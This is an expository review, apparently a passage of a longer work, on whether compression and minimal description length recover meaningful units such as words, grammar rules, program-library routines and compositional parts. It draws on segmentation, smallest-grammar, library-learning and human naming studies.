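The shortest description merges some words that the correct division keeps separate. "The" and "kitty" never occur apart in this sample, so a joint entry has the same eight letters as two separate entries but needs only one code. Merging "do" and "you" shortens the description for the same reason. Merging "you" and "see" makes it longer, because each also occurs without the other and the lexicon would then include the letters of both words twice.

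Brent and Cartwright tested the method on phonetic transcripts of nine mothers talking to children of about 18 months, with roughly 170 utterances from each mother. Their program started with whole utterances and added one or two boundaries at a time, always choosing the ones that gave the shortest description. On average, 41.3 per cent of the words it proposed were correct (precision), and it found 47.3 per cent of the words the mothers had used (recall). A word counted only if both its ends were right. Putting the correct number of boundaries in random places scored 13.4 per cent on both measures.

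They then required every word to contain a vowel, and to begin and end with consonants that English allows there. Precision rose to 75.7 per cent and recall to 68.3. The same rules raised the random method to 39.9 per cent, so a learner that knows how many words there are and a few facts about pronunciation does almost as well as compression alone.

### Why frequent phrases become single words

*A Bayesian framework for word segmentation* (Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson, 2009) uses 9,790 utterances (33,399 words) from the same collection. Its method searches for the most probable division of the text, which is also the shortest description, because an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode.

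The simpler of their two models treats words as independent. Each word is either new, and generated sound by sound, or a repeat of an earlier word, with common words the most likely to recur. The model's precision on whole words was 61.9 per cent and its recall 47.6 per cent. Of the boundaries it placed, 92.4 per cent were right, but it missed more than a third of the real ones. Nearly 30 per cent of the "words" it found were phrases such as "do you" and "what's that".

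The arithmetic for "what's that" shows why. "That" makes up 2.4 per cent of all the words in the transcripts but 46 per cent of the words that follow "what's". Coded independently, "what's" takes about 5.9 bits and "that" about 5.4, or 11.3 for the pair. Coded as a single word, the pair takes 7.0 bits. Merging its 263 occurrences saves about 900 bits after allowing for the effect on other words' codes, while the new entry takes only about 40 bits.

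Merging words saves nothing in a model where each word depends on the one before. After "what's", the word "that" takes only 1.1 bits, so the pair takes 5.9 + 1.1 = 7.0 bits, the same as the merged word, and needs no extra entry. Goldwater and colleagues' second model, which works this way, had a precision of 75.2 per cent and a recall of 69.6 per cent, and merged phrases fell to 12 per cent of its output. Hu and Guo (2025) reimplemented both models in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* and also found the second better.

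Two further tests suggest that the assumption of independence causes the simpler model's errors. When Goldwater and colleagues shuffled all the words in the transcripts, which makes the assumption true, the model reached a precision of 94.2 per cent and a recall of 97.1 per cent. When they kept the real word order but gave the model the list of real words and made any other entry extremely improbable, 21 per cent of its output still consisted of merged phrases.

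Brent's program, published in 1999, treats words as independent, yet its precision on these transcripts is 67.0 per cent and its recall 69.4. It did well because its search missed the best description. Goldwater and colleagues found that Brent's own model assigns a higher probability to their division of the text, which includes merged phrases, than to the one Brent's program produced. Their division is about an eighth shorter in bits, so a more thorough search would have found worse words.

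More text doesn't help such a learner either. The lexicon spells out a merged phrase only once, but using that entry shortens the encoded text each time the phrase occurs. According to de Marcken's *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (1996), another program by Cartwright and Brent found up to 95.6 per cent of the words in a very small sample, but its recall dropped sharply when it was given more text.

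Two learners that treat words as independent would therefore both have an entry for "what's that", and a joint description would list it as a shared component. If one of them took word order into account, the two could have different lexicons even after hearing the same speech.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the truly shortest program wouldn't treat words as independent. Goldwater and colleagues' results support this reply, since the best descriptions they found with the second model were about 9 per cent shorter than those with the first and contained better words. But the shortest program would also exploit regularities that have nothing to do with language. De Marcken's example is that English-speaking children often hear "eat your peas" but are not told to eat their plates. A learner that doesn't know what peas are can still save bits by storing "eatyourpeas" as a unit.

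### Phrases built from words

De Marcken accepts that such units will get into the lexicon and tries to make them harmless by building entries out of other entries. "National football league" is made of three other entries, and "football" has parts of its own, down to single letters. "Eatyourpeas" would still contain "eat", "your" and "peas".

An entry must save more bits than it takes to list. In one of de Marcken's lexicons, "pakistan" takes 47 bits to spell from smaller units, but its code is only 17 bits long. The word occurs ten times, so the entry saves about 30 bits each time, or 300 in all. After subtracting the bits needed to list it, the net saving is around 250 bits.

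De Marcken ran the program on the Brown corpus, a million words of English text, with the spaces and punctuation removed, and on four million characters of Chinese news. It found 90.5 per cent of the real words in the English text and 96.9 per cent in the Chinese. Its units cut across the boundary of a real word in 1.7 per cent of cases for English and 1.3 per cent for Chinese. In one such case, it built "infiltrated with neutrophils" from "infiltra", "tedwith" and "neutrophils".

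These recall figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because a word counts as found if it appears at any level of the tree. De Marcken's *Linguistic Structure as Composition and Perturbation* estimates that the trees contain about five times as many units as there are real words, so fewer than one unit in five is a word. The trees include nearly all the words, but the description doesn't distinguish them from the syllables below them or the phrases above them.

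One referent can also have several entries. When de Marcken applied the method to a computer's phonetic transcription of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud, the lexicon had separate entries for two pronunciations of "Goldman-Sachs". It also had several for "double quote", which the readers said whenever they came to a quotation mark.

### Mistakes or units of meaning

Scoring against the spaces in written text counts every merged phrase as a mistake. This is too harsh for an idiom like "kick the bucket", whose meaning people have to memorize as a whole. Brent and Cartwright suggest that speakers of the same language may differ in which phrases they memorize. It is also too harsh on units smaller than words. Goldwater and colleagues' second model often split off endings such as "-ing" and the plural "-s", which carry meaning of their own.

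Children make some of the same mergers. Goldwater and colleagues cite Ann Peters's research on young children who treat "thank you" and "look at this" as single units, though Goldwater's simpler model merged many more phrases than researchers have observed in children. Brent and Cartwright describe an experiment in which nine-month-olds heard the nonsense word "taris" and then listened longer to passages in which "is" always followed "guitar", as if they had heard "taris" there.

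Chinese is written without spaces, and there is no single standard for dividing it into words to score against. De Marcken cites studies in which people dividing the same sentences into words agreed on only 60 to 90 per cent of the words.

Frequency can't separate idioms from phrases that recur by coincidence. "Scratching her nose" occurs five times in the Brown corpus, and de Marcken doubts that any method could learn "kicking the bucket" from such a text without also learning "scratching her nose". Whether an idiom should count as a unit also depends on what the lexicon is for. A translator needs an entry for "kicking the bucket", but a speech recognizer can use the entries for its three words.

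Adding information about meaning does separate the two phrases. De Marcken paired 10,000 utterances by mothers with sets of symbols, one for each root word in the utterance, and had the program compress the words and symbols together. An entry in the lexicon could have symbols of its own or inherit them from its parts. When he tested the program on the text alone, 98.9 per cent of the symbols it supplied were right, and it supplied 93.6 per cent of those it should have. "Duck", "ducks" and "theducks" all had entries, but only the entry for "duck" listed the symbol for a duck, and the others inherited it. In a similar experiment with the Brown corpus, "scratching her nose" took its whole meaning from its parts, but "kicking the bucket" did not.

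This is good evidence that merged phrases do little damage if meanings are available. But the symbols came from someone who knew English and had already divided the meaning of each utterance into one piece per root word. The program had to work out which sounds go with which symbol, but it didn't have to discover concepts such as "duck".

### Equally small grammars

When codes are based on frequency, two ways of dividing a text rarely give descriptions of exactly the same length. Exact ties are easier to see in the smallest grammar problem, which is to find the smallest set of rewriting rules that generates one given text and nothing else. The size of a grammar is the number of symbols on the right-hand sides of its rules.

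Suppose a text without spaces contains "now" once, "where" once and "nowhere" twice, with different text between them. To keep the numbers small, "no", "w" and "here" each count as one symbol, so "now" and "where" have two symbols each and "nowhere" has three. The table shows how many symbols are needed for these four passages.

| Strings with their own rule | Passages | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
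| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "Now" | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| "Where" | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| "Nowhere" | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| "Now", and "nowhere" built from it | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| "Where", and "nowhere" built from it | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| "Now" and "where" | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Five grammars tie for the smallest. Two split "nowhere" into "now" and "here", and two split it into "no" and "where", which means nearly the opposite. A text with ten unrelated groups of passages like this one would have 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, equally small grammars. Every unit in the table is an ordinary stretch of the text, so these ties don't depend on an artificial operation like XOR.

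A code based on word frequencies would usually break the tie, but only in favour of the units that are more common in the rest of the text. If "now" and "here" are common enough there, the code will produce "now here" even when the sentence means "nowhere".

For a real text, nobody can list all the smallest grammars or even be sure of having found one. *Exact Algorithms and Complexity of the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) proves that every text has a smallest grammar for which we can choose one occurrence of each rule's string in the text so that no two chosen occurrences overlap. A program can therefore find a smallest grammar by trying every way of cutting the text into consecutive blocks, using the blocks as a candidate dictionary, and computing the shortest grammar for that dictionary by a standard method. But a text of n letters can be cut in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for only 100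 letters. Practical programs therefore return small grammars that may not be the smallest, and as with Brent's program, the units they return depend partly on how they search.

Siyari and Gallé (2016), in *The Generalized Smallest Grammar Problem*, write that nobody had successfully used the smallest grammar problem to infer the grammar of a language. They think the permitted rules are too narrow. In the original problem each symbol stands for exactly one string, so a rule can cover "see the kitty" but can't have a slot that either "kitty" or "dog" could fill. Their version lets a symbol have several expansions. On standard benchmarks it gave smaller models than the best existing approximations, and its rules matched the syntax of natural language much better. As with the word-pair model, changing which descriptions were allowed improved the units.

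### Counting only the structured part

Total length also says little about whether there is anything meaningful in a text to find, since random letters have the longest descriptions of all. Mahon (2025), in *Local Compositional Complexity*, measures only part of the description. For text, the description has three pieces:

- a codebook, which gives short names to sequences of characters and can build longer entries from shorter ones;
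- an index, which reproduces part of the text using those names and leaves blanks elsewhere;
- a residual, which fills in the blanks letter by letter.

Mahon looks for the description of a text with the smallest total length, then counts only the codebook and the index as the text's complexity. This resembles the split between structure and noise in algorithmic statistics, where the structural part could be information about which programs halt. Mahon avoids that problem by allowing only one kind of structure, in which neighbouring parts combine into larger ones, as letters form words and words form phrases.

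A practical search can end up far from the shortest description. In one small worked example, the search encodes a string of 55 letters, each an a, b or c, in 196.55 bits and counts 162.65 of them as structure. Writing out the letters would take at most 55 × log₂ 3, or about 87 bits, so the shortest description would have no codebook and no structure. Mahon warns that the search is approximate and might not have found the best encoding of this string.

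The method does better on longer texts, where a codebook entry can be used often enough to save far more space than it takes up. Mahon applied it to the first 7,500 characters of Wikipedia articles in English, German and Irish. All three languages scored high, with Irish slightly lower. Random strings scored zero, although they had the longest total descriptions. Strings that repeated a short random sequence scored very low, and strings of five English words in random order scored well below real English. Sequences of up to about ten characters often recurred by chance in the random strings, but never often enough for a codebook entry to shorten the description. This is useful evidence that the method can reject accidental regularities within a single text, which a rule that counts anything repeated as meaningful would have accepted.

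Photographs and recorded speech also scored higher than noise and simple patterns. In another test, Mahon used the Arecibo message, 1,679 bits that astronomers broadcast into space as a picture of 73 rows and 23 columns. Someone who received the bits without instructions wouldn't know how wide to make the picture. The correct shape scored highest of those Mahon tried. The shape with the second-highest score, 77 rows by 22 columns, shows the same figures slanted to the left.

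No one has proved that every readable message gets a high score or that everything else gets a low one, and Mahon doubts this can be proved without a formal account of what makes a message readable. The experiments compare total scores and don't check whether the codebook entries are words. A phrase like "scratching her nose" would add to the score in the same way as an idiom. As with condensation's scores, relabelling the symbols wouldn't change the score, so it doesn't depend on what the text is about.

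## Program libraries compared with what people name

Spaces in text show which units readers recognize as words. The names people give to pieces of a program, or to parts of what it builds, similarly show which units people recognize. Programmers who keep writing similar code usually move the common part into a named routine, and a collection of such routines is a library. Library learning automates this by taking many programs and looking for routines that minimize the total length of the library and the programs rewritten to use it. For two programs, this total is nearly the proposal's sum K(A) + K(B) + K(C), except that it counts symbols of written code instead of using shortest program lengths.

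### A vowel and a fragment

Suppose one program replaces every vowel in a word with "s", and another adds an "s" after every consonant. Both have to spell out "a or e or i or o or u", which takes nine symbols. The second program needs this list because it defines a consonant as any letter not on it. A library routine for the list, which has the obvious name "vowel", takes nine symbols once and shortens each program by eight, so the total is 16 − 9 = 7 symbols shorter.

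Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, give three arithmetic programs whose best routine has no name:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x), for each x in a list
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

All three programs contain 3 + α × β, with different values for α and β. Nobody has a word for "three more than a product". The programs have 25 symbols in total, counting two for going through the list. With a routine for 3 + α × β they have 19, and the routine itself has five, which makes 24. By this simple count, a routine for 3 + α, which fits in four places, also gives a total of 24, but Bowers and colleagues' cost function favours the longer routine.

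The size of the saving doesn't show which routine people would name. Each use of the arithmetic fragment saves two symbols, so 20 uses would save a net 35, five times as many as the vowel routine saves here. The fragment would then enter the library because it was frequent, as "what's that" entered the lexicons.

### The routines DreamCoder found

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the modern form of the method. In each cycle, the system searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, adds to its library the routines that best compress the solutions, and trains a neural network to guide the next search. It trains the network partly on random programs built from the library.

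Earlier systems looked for repeated pieces of code, but DreamCoder first rewrites each solution in equivalent forms. For example, its first programs for doubling every number in a list and for subtracting one from each were long and clumsy. Rewriting them exposed a common part, "do this to each item", which programmers call map. The programs could be rewritten in about 10^14 ways, even with a limit on the number of steps, so the system stores the rewritten versions in a compact form that it can search in minutes.

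The table lists some of the routines that Ellis and colleagues found in the libraries.

| Tasks | What the system started with | Routines it added |
|---|---|---|
| 218 list problems | Common list functions | Filter, maximum, nth largest |
| 160 line drawings | Pen movements and arithmetic | Polygons, circles, spirals, radial symmetry |
| 107 block towers | Movements of a simulated hand | Arches, staircases, bridges |
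| 60 physical laws and identities | List functions and arithmetic | Inner product, vector sum, inverse-square law |
| 20 programming exercises | Recursion and a few instructions from 1959 Lisp | Fold, unfold, map, length |

Later routines often use earlier ones. The system learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. This takes five calls to routines in the library, compared with 32 calls in the starting language.

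This is the best evidence so far that compression can recover concepts, because nobody gave the system names or told it that some of the drawings were polygons. Storing whole solutions without compressing them also worked less well on new tasks. But Ellis and colleagues matched the routines to familiar ideas after reading the libraries, and didn't count how many had no familiar counterpart. They also chose drawings from families that people recognize. A learner that compresses many polygons well is likely to find a routine for polygons, so we can't infer from this what it would find in less tidy data.

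### Names for routines that already exist

Bowers and colleagues' program, Stitch, is between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression stage. It starts with an incomplete routine such as "3 + something" and fills in the gap step by step. Each step can only reduce the number of places where the routine fits, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completion could save and drop the incomplete routine if that wouldn't beat the best one found so far. It adds one routine at a time, which doesn't guarantee the best library. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* that finding just one best routine is NP-complete even when every program is a flat list of symbols, so no known method solves every case quickly.

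Stitch labels its routines with numbers. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines Stitch with language models. One model writes programs, and a second reads examples of each routine in use, then names and describes it. The vowel routine comes from *LILO*, where the second model renamed it from fn_42 to "vowel_regex". The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

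| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with numbered routines | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named routines | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Language model, systematic search and named routines | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

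The language model performed worse with numbered routines, apparently because it couldn't tell what they were for. Naming the routines recovered some of the lost performance in two of the three domains, but the model still did no better than it had without a library. With systematic search added, the library helped noticeably only for drawings, where results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points) that the gain is uncertain. A routine can therefore shorten a set of programs without helping a second agent that has to work out what it does.

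Some of the names were also poor or wrong. Two routines for drawing polygons had names that described moving and rotating the pen in a loop but didn't mention polygons. The model correctly described one routine as increasing an angle at each step, then applied a similar idea to later routines. It didn't make clear which angle it meant in one of them, and in another it described a constant length as doubling.

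The success with vowels depended heavily on English. A brute-force search for the list of vowels would have to try up to 26⁵ letter combinations, or almost 12 million. The language model could write the list at once because the task descriptions mentioned vowels and it had already learned which letters they are. Stitch then extracted a concept that the model had put into the programs.

### How often anyone uses a routine again

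A library is supposed to contain routines that help with more than one task. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked this for two systems with reported gains in mathematics. LEGO-Prover uses language models to write formal proofs and build a store of lemmas, or intermediate results. TroVE uses a language model to write Python functions while it answers questions.

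LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but in the logs of its successful attempts, only 1,233 of them reached the part of the system that writes the final proofs. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A search by name alone, which allows for small edits, found six that appeared in two solutions. Over 3,201 questions, TroVE ended up with 15 functions and reused two of them in correct answers: a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

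Preventing reuse did little harm to performance. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave LEGO-Prover a separate store for each of 12 problems, it solved one fewer. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects they tested. They attribute the systems' gains mainly to repeated attempts, error correction and voting among answers. They also suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied to reward new functions, since standard Python libraries already contain most of what the questions have in common.

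Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, repeated the test of LEGO-Prover with three newer models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. This time they found no lemma copied word for word into two successful proofs. They also looked for looser reuse by measuring how much of a lemma would have to change for it to appear in a proof. Lemmas given to the model resembled parts of single proofs more than other lemmas did, but they were no more likely to resemble parts of two proofs. LEGO-Prover also used about six times as much computation per attempt as a simpler method, or 14 times as much with o3-mini. With equal computation, GPT-4o-mini solved 17.5 per cent of the test problems with LEGO-Prover and 35.9 per cent with the simpler method.

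These results are evidence against assuming that a routine is reusable just because a language model wrote it for reuse. They are weaker evidence against compression, since neither system used compression to choose its library. Adding a lemma to the library makes the total description longer if the lemma appears in only one proof, so a compressor would have left out nearly all of these lemmas.

Language models may also reuse ideas without reusing code. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) presents evidence that a model reading a request for code forms an internal state that separates what the program computes from its programming language and its method. Interventions on this state could change the computation, the language or the method separately, and a state formed from one code example worked for writing the same computation in other languages.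 This is close to what the proposal means by a common stage. Comparing written programs could miss this stage, because two programs in different languages may share few symbols.

People reuse what they store. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build a series of patterns from simple shapes, and let them save any intermediate result as a "helper". Nearly everyone saved some, and people typically needed about four steps for patterns that took about nine operations from scratch. In one of the two experiments, where the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, the most popular helpers compressed the whole series, including patterns still to come, better than helpers chosen to compress only the patterns so far.

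Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helper routines with future tasks in mind. The comparison somewhat favors people because it pools the choices of 30 participants, and nobody has yet built the forecasting model that would explain those choices. Still, it suggests that the shortest description of what someone has done so far can leave out a routine they have kept for future tasks.

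### Naming towers

The closest test of the whole question is a building task for two people. In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, McCarthy, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) put 98 people into 49 pairs online. One person in each pair, the Architect, saw a picture of two block towers side by side and sent written instructions to the other, the Builder, who couldn't see the picture or reply. The Architect could watch the Builder place each block, and both saw how well the result matched the picture.

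Each tower consisted of two horizontal and two vertical blocks. There were only three towers, and each of the three possible pairs appeared once in each of four rounds, so people built 12 scenes and saw every tower eight times.

The first attempts were accurate, with roughly one block out of place, and accuracy improved over later rounds. Instructions became about 11 words shorter per scene with each round. Architects used words such as "block" and "horizontal" less often, and "shape" and "C" more often. Two annotators who didn't know which round a message came from marked what each expression referred to. Their annotations showed a shift from single blocks to whole towers. The vocabularies of different pairs became less alike over the four rounds.

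McCarthy and colleagues then ran a library learner on the 49 sequences of scenes. It began with commands to place a horizontal or vertical block and to move left or right by a given number of steps. After each scene it chose the library that minimized

w × (number of commands in the library) + (total length of the shortest programs for the scenes so far).

A new routine is therefore worth adding if it shortens the programs by more than w in total. This differs slightly from the usual objective because the penalty for adding a routine doesn't depend on its length. McCarthy and colleagues tried values of w from 1.5 to 9.6 and sorted the resulting routines by hand into parts of towers, whole towers and whole scenes.

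The learner found routines for whole towers over a wide range of w, which matches what people came to name. But it always found parts of towers first, such as the two blocks at the lower left of both the "L" and the "C", and people rarely named those. This order makes sense for a compressor, because two towers in the first scene can share a part, but no tower can repeat until the second scene. So compression predicted the units people named, along with others they rarely named. The comparison was only by level and did not score how well individual routines matched individual expressions.

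A second part of the model chose the Architect's instructions by weighing the chance of being understood against their length. If length didn't matter, the simulated Architect kept describing single blocks even when it had routines for towers. If length mattered a lot, it switched to larger units by the third round and caused more mistakes. A weight of 0.3 on length, where 1 would mean that nothing else counted, came closest to the human pattern. Having a routine and having a name for it are separate steps in this model. People may likewise have recognized the smaller parts as units without mentioning them, though McCarthy and colleagues leave this open.

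The study can't separate the effects of compression and perception either. People may have seen each tower as a single object from the start, whether or not it was repeated. It also helps that people already know the shapes of the letters C and L. One could test these explanations by repeating a group of blocks that saves just as much code but doesn't look like one object.

The model also can't show how two people come to share a routine, because it gives the Architect and the Builder the same library at every stage. *PACE* (2024) criticizes the model for fixing in advance what messages mean, even messages that nobody has used yet, and proposes a version in which both agents learn the signals by playing the game.

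The task checks what a phrase refers to, which program length doesn't. If the Architect writes "C shape" and the Builder puts up the right four blocks, they are using the phrase for the same tower. Another pair can use a different name for that tower and do just as well.

### Libraries scored against descriptions

In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) tested more directly how well program libraries match people's words. They generated 2,000 drawings and block structures in eight categories, including vehicles, furniture and castles, and asked 465 people to describe how to make some of them. For each category they compared four libraries. The smallest had only basic shapes, and each larger one added routines for bigger parts, up to nearly whole objects. They used a simple translation model to measure how well programs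 written with each library predicted the words in descriptions left out of its training.

Libraries with parts of intermediate size, such as wheels and windows, usually predicted the words best. They also had the lowest total when Wong and colleagues added the number of routines in the library to the average length of a program. This total and the word predictions agreed in most categories but not all.

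This supports a link between compression and naming, with two reservations. First, Wong and colleagues built the libraries from the same routines that had generated the objects, so someone had already divided a vehicle into wheels and windows. The test shows which size of part people prefer, but it doesn't include awkward fragments that compress equally well. Second, they scored the libraries using average program length, whereas library learning uses the total. Each category has 250 objects, so using the total would give program length 250 times as much weight and could make the largest library score best.

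People's words also depended on more than the shape. They could call the same circle a knob on furniture and a wheel on a vehicle. One routine draws both, much as one routine served for tides and buses.

### Defining compositionality by reuse

A further proposal uses reuse within a shortest description to define compositionality, the property of being built from parts that combine in regular ways. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, apply it to representations, such as the activity of a neural network in response to many pictures. They assume that the shortest program for a representation Z has a particular form. It gives each observation a "sentence" of symbols, includes a rule for which sentences are likely, and has a function f that turns sentences into activity. If W is the set of sentences, the degree of compositionality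 is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W).

The ratio is high when Z is complex but easy to produce from its sentences. Suppose there are 10,000 observations, each described by three words from a vocabulary of ten. There are 1,000 possible sentences, so specifying one takes about ten bits, and specifying one for every observation takes about 100,000 bits. Each sentence stands for a pattern of 300 bits.

If the patterns are unrelated, f has to be a lookup table of 1,000 × 300 = 300,000 bits, and C is 400,000/300,000, or about 1.3. If each word always contributes the same 100 bits, f needs only ten entries, or 1,000 bits, and C is 101,000/1,000 = 101. The definition therefore gives lookup tables a low C, and a shared component might be a lookup table, according to the objection. In tests on artificial representations, Elmoznino and colleagues found that C also fell when a word's contribution depended on its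 neighbours, as it does in idioms.

They argue that the parts are intrinsic to the representation because the best compression determines them. The earlier ties count against this. If the words were strings of random bits, replacing one word with its XOR with another would take only one extra instruction. C would hardly change, so the degree of compositionality could be well defined even though the parts were not.

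Moving the lookup table does change C. The sentences could be the 300-bit patterns themselves, and the rule for which sentences are likely could contain the list of 1,000 allowed patterns. The total is still about 400,000 bits, but f now only has to copy its input, so K(Z|W) falls to a few bits and the lookup table gets an enormous score. Elmoznino and colleagues describe the sentences as made of short parts, which would exclude this version. But then the choice between the two descriptions depends on the requirement that parts be short, not on minimal length.
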